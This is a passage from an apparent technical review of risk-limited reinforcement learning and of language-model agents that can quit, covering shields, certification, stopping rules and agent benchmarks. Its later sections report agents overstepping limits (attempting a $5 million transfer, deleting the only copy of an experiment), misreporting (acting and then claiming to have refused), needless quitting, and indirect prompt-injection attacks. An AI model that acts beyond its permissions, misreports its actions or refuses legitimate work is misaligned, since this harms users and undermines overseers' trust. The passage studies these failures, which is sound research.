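An agent that always stops at once passes every test, and a randomised policy can pass partly because it skips the mission in many episodes. The policy that runs the 20-action mission in 27.5% of episodes would run it only about 16 times in 59 tests. These tests check the average failure rate over the random draws and give little information about the mission itself.

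### Building a shield from data

So far the designer has gathered data first and planned afterwards. An agent can also learn the probabilities while it acts, and use what it has learned to restrict its own choices. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compute a shield from a fixed set of past runs. They assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. For each transition, they put an interval around the observed frequency with a margin of

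√( ln(2/δ) / 2N ),

where N is the number of times the agent took that action in that state and δ is the permitted chance that the interval misses the true value. The shield then uses the worst probabilities inside the intervals. In most of the experiments on four benchmarks, it prevented unsafe policies and raised both average and worst-case performance, especially when data were scarce.

The agent may also not know which transitions are possible. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers this case by assuming a known minimum probability for any transition that exists. Without such a minimum, no amount of data can rule out a rare failure. If the minimum is 1%, 299 tries of an action without a failure are enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the action cannot fail.

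Brorholt and colleagues start with no data and let the agent gather it while learning by trial and error. Every 1,000 episodes, the program re-estimates the probabilities and rebuilds the shield. The study compares three kinds of estimate: a single best guess; intervals with a statistical guarantee, like those of Galesloot and colleagues; and narrower intervals that shift as data arrive but carry no guarantee.

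When failure probabilities are estimated as intervals, a robust shield uses the worst value in each interval and an optimistic shield uses the best. If an action's failure probability lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a robust shield blocks it and an optimistic one permits it. An optimistic shield may permit actions that exceed the limit, but a robust shield can block a safe action for lack of data, and the agent then never collects the data that would show the action to be safe.

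During training, the agent therefore ignores the shield on a random 5% of steps. When random exploration also had to obey the shield, the agent missed better routes in two of the five environments. Because of these unshielded steps, the limit doesn't cover training. In an episode of 100 steps, the agent takes an average of five random actions with no protection.

The five environments have between 202 and 2,000 states. In "aircraft", a plane has to avoid another that changes altitude at random. In "antlion", an ant has to get past a predator, and in "sinkholes", the agent has to reach goals without falling into holes. The other two are the crossroads and gravity tests described earlier. Gravity is closest to the problem in this report, because the agent visits a series of increasingly risky checkpoints and can leave early through an exit.

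In the gravity environment, the unshielded agent earned 30.35 units and was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes. With a shield built from the true probabilities, it earned 19.86 units and was unsafe in 4.5%. The adaptive shield with narrower intervals was about as safe, at 3.9%, but the agent earned only 8.27 units. With the guaranteed intervals, the final policy was never unsafe but had a reward of −2.56, so the penalties for moving exceeded its checkpoint rewards. Much of the reward was lost because the probabilities were unknown, rather than because of the danger itself.

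The delay between updates also matters. Each cell shows the final policy's reward and its share of unsafe episodes, averaged over 100 repetitions.

| Environment | Update every 250 episodes | Every 500 | Every 1,000 | Every 1,500 | Every 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 14.94, 12.9% | 14.99, 10.5% | 14.89, 8.3% | 14.81, 7.8% | 14.72, 7.0% |
| Antlion | −10.74, 9.7% | −10.46, 11.0% | 5.27, 4.5% | 6.17, 3.7% | 6.06, 4.0% |
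| Sinkholes | 78.71, 5.4% | 84.78, 4.1% | 57.05, 3.6% | 54.40, 3.6% | 57.93, 3.6% |
| Gravity | −2.32, 0.0% | 2.95, 1.9% | 8.27, 3.9% | 11.02, 3.5% | 12.92, 8.2% |

No delay is best everywhere. In crossroads, which the table omits, the final policy took the safe road at every delay.

In aircraft, the unsafe share exceeds the shield's 5% threshold at every delay, even though the shield is robust. The agent settles early on a mediocre route, and the data it collects there narrows the intervals for that route. Unexplored routes keep wide intervals and look worse, so the shield keeps the agent on the familiar route. A pessimistic estimate is a safe choice only if every option has been tested about equally well.

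### Certifying a policy chosen from the same data

Lu and Yi deal with the problem of the twenty tested policies without a new test for the winner. They first draw the same number of sample outcomes for every action in every state. For each state and action, they collect all the probability distributions that are statistically close to the observed frequencies. They then work backwards through the episode, using at each step whichever of these distributions gives the highest probability of breaking the limit. This gives an upper bound on each policy's true risk, and with high probability the bounds hold for all the policies at once, including one chosen after looking at the data.

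Up to logarithmic factors, the number of samples needed for each action in each state grows in proportion to

1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²),

where ε is the acceptable loss of reward and ρ is a safety margin. The method promises to do nearly as well as the best policy that stays at least ρ below the limit. The second term is the price of working close to the limit. The five-action plan is 0.1 percentage points below 5% and the four-action plan is about 1 point below, so the five-action plan needs roughly a hundred times as much data.

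Guarantees that cover a whole model require more data than a test of one number. The table applies three methods to the running example, with 95% confidence, an observed failure rate of exactly 1% and only that one action unknown.

| Method | Observed actions to justify four | Observed actions to justify five |
|---|---|---|
| Single test with the normal approximation | 3,600 | 630,000 |
| Set of close distributions, as in Lu and Yi | 42,000 | 9 million |
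| Interval margin, as in Galesloot and colleagues | 290,000 | 52 million |

The interval margin does worst because it is as wide for a 1% risk as for a 50% risk, though rare events vary much less.

If no policy passes, the algorithm reports "unresolved" instead of returning one. One test has eight decision points. Each offers a safe action, which has a 0.2% chance of leading to a bad state, and a more rewarding action, which has a 1.4% to 4% chance. The probability of reaching the bad state in the first 14 steps must not exceed 13%. With 1,000 samples per action, the algorithm never returned a policy. With 2,000 it returned one in 30 of 150 trials, and with 5,000 or more it always did. Every policy it returned met the limit. At 8 million samples per action, the average reward was within 0.1% of the best possible.

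A second algorithm learns a policy by trial and error, then checks it on new episodes. In the same problem, it trained on 168 million episodes and tested one policy on 602,267 more. The observed violation rate was 12.62%, or 12.79% with the margin for error added, just under the limit. Episode counts this large are realistic only in simulation, but a policy needs testing on this scale if its owner wants to use almost the whole limit.

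### Training that ends at the first violation

Many learning programs avoid explicit risk limits and simply end a training episode when something goes wrong. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, give this practice a formal basis. They start from a constrained MDP with a budget for costs and add a final state, which the agent enters as soon as its accumulated cost exceeds the budget. The agent then receives a reward rₑ chosen by the designer. The result is an unconstrained MDP, so any standard learning algorithm can be used.

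If rₑ is low enough, the best policy in the new problem is provably also the best policy in the constrained one. The proof assumes that each action's outcome is deterministic, so a policy either stays within the budget or breaks it. A policy that stays within the budget earns the same in both problems. A policy that breaks it receives rₑ, which the designer can set low enough to make that policy worse than any permitted one.

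The argument fails when every action carries some risk. In the running example, a termination reward of −100 makes the agent stop before its first action, because no possible gain justifies even a 1% chance of that loss. A "low enough" termination reward therefore amounts to a risk limit of zero. Kushwaha and colleagues describe an absorbing failure state with a heavy penalty as a way to write constraints that allow no violation. To get the five-action plan, the designer has to set rₑ between −95 and −94. This value is the negative of the failure penalty λ, so the designer still has to find λ when using forced termination.

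Sun and colleagues also apply the method to tasks that permit some violations, by training as if none were allowed. In one task, the agent collects apples and may hit a bomb once in ten games on average, but each training game ends at the first bomb. In their benchmarks, the stricter rule produced higher reward and fewer violations than the standard methods. They also give a counterexample in which the agent starts inside a ring of forbidden ground that it may cross once. If every training episode ends at the ring, the agent never learns what to do outside it.

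Ending episodes early also narrows the agent's overall experience. The researchers gave their agent a short memory of recent steps to help it cope with unfamiliar states. In a maze with lava, it reached the goal safely in 10 of 10 trials on an easy version and 8 of 10 on a hard one. None of the three comparison methods succeeded in more than 4 trials on the easy version or 2 on the hard one.

A softer version ends the episode only with some probability when a constraint is violated. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) uses it to train a controller for catching tumbling objects. The probability rises with the severity of the violation, up to a maximum set for each constraint. A maximum of 1 makes the constraint hard, while a lower one lets the agent recover from a mistake and learn from it.

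*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) shows that such training solves a problem that limits the chance of termination before a random end time, set by the discount factor. This limit can differ greatly from a limit on total failure risk. With γ = 0.95, an agent that repeats a 1% risk forever has an 83% chance of surviving to the random end time, though it is certain to fail eventually. The paper also proves that the method cannot generally replace a limit on total cost, because a policy's expected cost can grow without bound while its survival score stays the same.

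An agent receives a penalty when a violation forces the episode to end, but collects what it holds if it chooses to stop first. Training on forced endings can teach an agent to avoid dangerous actions when safer ones exist, but it can't replace the stop action. Without a stop action, the agent in the running example can only continue until it fails, so every policy earns zero whatever penalty the designer sets.

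## Language-model agents that can quit

A language-model agent is a program that works on a task by calling tools, such as a web search, a file system or a bank's payment service. The language model reads the result of each call before choosing the next, sometimes hundreds of times. It can also stop and hand the task back to the user. The formal model seems to fit such an agent well, but nobody supplies the agent's failure probabilities, and its failures often go unnoticed.

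### Tool calls as actions

An action is one tool call, with the reasoning before it and the result after it. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts tools into three kinds. Lookup tools read data, verification tools check a condition, and commit tools change something, for example by sending a payment. A bad lookup can mislead the agent, but the irreversible damage comes from commits.

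Failure can mean that the agent doesn't complete the task, or that it does harm along the way. The owner has to decide which of these the risk limit covers, because either can happen without the other.

Most tests of agents give one point for a finished task and nothing for an unfinished one. The agent therefore earns nothing until the last step, as in the 20-action mission. Without a risk limit, it has a reason to stop early only if stopping has value in itself, for instance because a person then takes over.

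### Telling an agent that it may quit

In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested 12 language models on 144 simulated tasks with tools such as bank accounts, health records and door locks. The user's request was always harmless but left out something important. They ran each model with three prompts. The first didn't mention quitting, the second allowed the agent to quit at any time, and the third required it to quit if it could not rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. Another language model simulated the tools and scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

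In one task, the user wants to send all their Bitcoin to an address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses. Under the first prompt, the agent sends the money to the first address. Under the second, it notices the ambiguity and sends the money anyway. Under the third, it stops and asks which address to use.

Permission to quit raised the average safety score by 0.17. Explicit instructions raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks, and its safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22 with almost no loss of helpfulness.

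The average loss in helpfulness looks small partly because it combines two groups of models. The six proprietary models gained 0.64 in safety and lost about 0.10 in helpfulness, with GPT-4o losing 0.31. The open-weight models became slightly more helpful, but five of the six quit fewer than 9% of their tasks, so quitting explains little of that change.

Every task contained a trap, so the study can't show how often these agents would quit tasks they should finish. An agent that quits before its first tool call gets the full safety score, just as an agent that stops immediately meets any risk limit. The third prompt, read literally, sets the risk limit at zero, so an agent in the running example would never act.

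### Pairing tasks to catch needless quitting

*AgentAbstain* can detect unnecessary quitting because it tests models on 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should act in one task of each pair. The other task differs in a single detail of the request, the environment or the tools, which makes acting wrong. A model gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so a model that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random scores at most 25%.

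The benchmark covered 17 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 59.5%, and the average was 45.7%. Models acted correctly in 80.6% of the tasks that called for action, but correctly held back in only 59.1% of the others. They were no more careful when an action would change something than when the user only wanted information.

In the tasks where the agent should have held back, Liu and colleagues found three kinds of failure. In 19.7% of runs the agent went ahead. In 17.8% it took no harmful action but never told the user that something was wrong. In 2.6% it acted and then claimed to have refused. Three models tried to transfer $5 million, and the payment failed only because the simulated account held too little money.

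In some tasks, the warning sign appeared only after the agent had started work. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, the sign had already appeared in a tool result the agent received. These agents often continued after a bad result, which removes the value of an inspection.

### A fixed reward for stopping

A stopping rule can also use an estimate of the agent's chance of success. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, apply this to a model that reasons in text before it answers. Each token, a word or part of a word, is an action, and the model can also choose to stop. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and stopping earns a fixed reward r, which represents the value of passing the question to a person or a stronger model. If V is the probability that the model will reach a correct answer by continuing to the end, it should stop as soon as

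V < r.

Choosing at random has no benefit here, as with any fixed penalty for failure. The exact value of continuing includes the option to stop later, so it depends on the stopping rule that the researchers are trying to find. To avoid this circularity, they use the value of never stopping.

The rule provably never does worse on average than never stopping or always stopping. It is the best possible rule if the underlying model already answers as well as any model could and there is no penalty for departing from a reference model. Otherwise it may stop too early. Suppose r is 0.5 and V is 0.45, and the next sentence will either raise V to 0.9 or reduce it to 0, with equal probability. The rule stops and earns 0.5, but waiting for one more sentence earns 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7 on average. Agents that use tools would often face this problem, because a single lookup can show whether a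 task is possible.

The fixed reward r for stopping is equivalent to a penalty for failure. If stopping earns nothing and a wrong answer carries a penalty of λ, the model should continue only while V is above λ/(1 + λ). A reward of 0.5 therefore corresponds to a penalty of 1, and a reward of 0.95 to a penalty of 19. The rule doesn't limit the share of wrong answers, but an owner could adjust r by bisection until the share met a limit.

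In the experiments, a small neural network estimated V from the model's internal activations. The language model Phi-3 normally answers 16% of a set of olympiad mathematics problems correctly. When the rule stopped 90% of attempts, 64% of the remaining answers were correct, compared with 34% for the other methods. Phi-3 therefore answered 3.6% of all problems incorrectly under the rule and 6.6% under the other methods, so only the rule would have met a 5% limit. However, the share of problems Phi-3 solved fell from 16% to 6.4% under the rule.

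### A risk budget for the whole task

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to tracking how much of the allowed risk remains. It gives each step a risk score, based on fixed rules about the tool call and a language model's judgement, and subtracts that score from a shared budget. Before each step, it samples possible outputs and estimates their scores. It then averages the highest scores, weighting the worst most heavily, and checks whether the result fits within the remaining budget.

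The researchers tested the method against attackers who try to make the agent follow harmful instructions. For indirect attacks, which work through material the agent reads, the method reduced the success rate against an agent based on Llama 3 70B from 45.5% to 14.0%. The best alternative defence reduced it to 34.5%. With Qwen2 72B, the method was only slightly better than the best alternative, at 17.1% against 17.5%.

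Each step uses up some of the budget according to how risky it looks, even if nothing goes wrong. If only actual damage counted, an agent that took risks and got lucky would keep its full budget, and the method would have the same weakness as a shield that ignores past risk. But the budget is in points rather than probabilities, so an owner can't tell what chance of failure it permits.

None of the four studies imposes a chance constraint:

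| Study | What makes the agent stop | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Bonagiri and colleagues | Written instructions | No numerical limit |
| Liu and colleagues | The model's own judgement | None, since the benchmark only scores the choice |
| Davidov and colleagues | An estimated chance of success below a set value | Threshold, equivalent to a price of failure |
| Pan and colleagues | A high estimated cost for the next step | Limit on the worst costs |

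### Language models on the balloon task

The balloon task shows more directly how a model weighs further reward against losing what it has. In *CogBench*, Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024) gave the task to models of the GPT-4 generation and found that each model either never took a risk or always risked everything. Llama 2 70B and its chat version earned the same score with opposite strategies.

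In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) studied four small open-weight models. They pushed each model towards or away from risk by changing its internal activations, then measured its answers to two questionnaires and its choices in the balloon task and a similar card game. Changes based on descriptions of personality or of risk-taking people shifted the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests but the choices in none of 40. Changes based on the model's own past choices shifted its behaviour in all 16 tests, but only 7% of the effect carried over to the other game. Asking a model whether it is cautious is therefore a poor way to predict when it will stop.

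Larger models may be more consistent. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) tested six, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on flying a drone, assessing patients and investing. Five kept the same order from most cautious to boldest in all three tasks. The exception, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two. In these tasks the model chooses a level of risk but doesn't build up a total that it could lose, so the results don't show when it would stop to keep its gains.

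### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

To set a risk limit, a planner needs to know how the chance of failure grows with the length of a task. The best-known data come from METR, a research organisation that measures a task's length by the time a person needs to complete it. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) finds that a constant chance of failure for each minute of that time explains these data about as well as METR's own curve. At a constant rate, an agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks would succeed a quarter of the time on two-hour tasks. Ord suggests that long tasks consist of many subtasks, and that failing any one of them means failing the whole task.

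A constant rate implies that agents reach 80% success on tasks about three times shorter than those on which they reach 50%. METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the tasks had to be four to six times shorter. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate after a new analysis fitted the curve

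success at length t = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ),

where s sets the scale. The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls with length if k is below 1. The estimates were about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people. The difference is large under a tight limit. If an agent succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks, a 5% limit on failure allows tasks of about 4.4 minutes at a constant rate, but only 47 seconds if k is 0.6.

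The average failure rate across tasks can fall over time even if the risk within each task stays constant. Suppose half of all tasks have a 0.5% chance of failure per minute and the other half 5%. The average is 2.75% in the first minute but only about 0.8% after an hour, because most of the runs that haven't failed by then are on the easier tasks. The faulty part produced the same effect, and Ord warned of it in a 2025 footnote.

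Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the fitted curves are compatible with constant or even rising risk within each task. Repeated runs of the same task can help distinguish these cases. If the risk within a task follows the same type of curve, two runs of the task are as likely to both succeed as one run of a task 2^(1/k) times as long, which is twice as long when the rate is constant (k = 1).

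In METR's repeated runs, Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model. For the five leading models in the older data set, the evidence favoured a rising rate. In the newer set, the evidence for a rising rate depended on how METR had obtained the human times, and it disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. The analysis also assumes that the spread of task difficulty is the same at every length, so an apparent rise could mean that longer tasks are harder per minute. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* similarly treats length as a difficulty rating, which fits the data about as well as a constant rate does.

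A planner therefore can't get the risk of the next tool call from METR's curves. To estimate it, an owner has to run the agent repeatedly on the intended tasks, and a tighter limit requires more runs.

### Errors that nobody notices

The risk of a tool call also depends on whether the agent's previous step was correct. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. In software engineering, 3.0% of steps after a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

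If the software rates held throughout, about 4.8% of steps would be wrong. A planner that treated errors as independent would estimate a 25% chance that a 28-step run has no errors, but the true chance would be 43% because errors cluster. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimates that 20% to 48% of failures on three agent benchmarks resemble cases in which an agent's earlier mistakes lead to more.

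Adding "the last step was wrong" to the state would fix the model, but the agent often doesn't know when a step was wrong. In 38.5% of the runs with an identifiable first mistake, the agent never noticed it. Of the failed runs in software engineering and computer use, 84.1% ended on a step that looked correct. Other language models are also poor at finding the errors. The best of six leading models located the first mistake in fewer than a third of runs, although a much smaller model that Rahman and colleagues trained for this task did better.

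The agent therefore needs a planning method that handles hidden states, such as RAO∗. If it counts every step that returns no error message as a success, it will underestimate its risk.

### Errors that don't end the episode

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that if each step is right 99% of the time, the chance of an error-free run falls below one half at 69 steps, but that an agent may still succeed after making an error. It distinguishes clean runs, contaminated runs that can recover, and runs that have failed irreversibly.

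In the study of 2,518 runs, agents solved the task in 30.5% of the runs where they made at least one mistake. The share was 72% in software engineering, where failed tests reveal errors, and 19% in computer use. Weaker models recover less often. In *ReflectPO* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B made errors in 79% of runs on one benchmark and 96% on another, and it corrected all its errors in only about 14% of the runs that had any.

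Repairing errors can let an agent take many more actions. Suppose each action in the running example has a 1% chance of an error, and the agent has time to repair errors at the software-engineering rate. Only 0.28% of actions then lead to failure, and the 5% limit allows 18 actions instead of five. At the computer-use rate, the limit allows six.

An agent can also cause harm in a run that continues and succeeds. Rahman and colleagues flagged 65 unsafe actions, of which 75% were irreversible. In one run, the agent freed disk space by deleting the only copy of a long experiment, and still passed its test. The agent loses no reward for such an action, so only a separate limit can discourage it. The model must then include the binary flag for past violations.

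### When quitting does harm

Seven models in *AgentAbstain* cancelled a user's flight before detecting that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Stopping was safe before the cancellation but not after it, when it would leave the user with no flight. The failure probability of stopping therefore has to depend on the state, as it does for a drone that must land.

Tests can miss the harm done by quitting halfway through a task. One of the simulated tools in the quitting study dispatches emergency services, but the study's safety score counts only risky tool calls, so an agent that abandoned an emergency call halfway through would lose no safety points.

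An agent can keep quitting safe for longer by choosing the order of its actions. If it checks the rebooking instructions and finds a replacement seat before it cancels anything, it can stop after either step and leave the user with the original flight.
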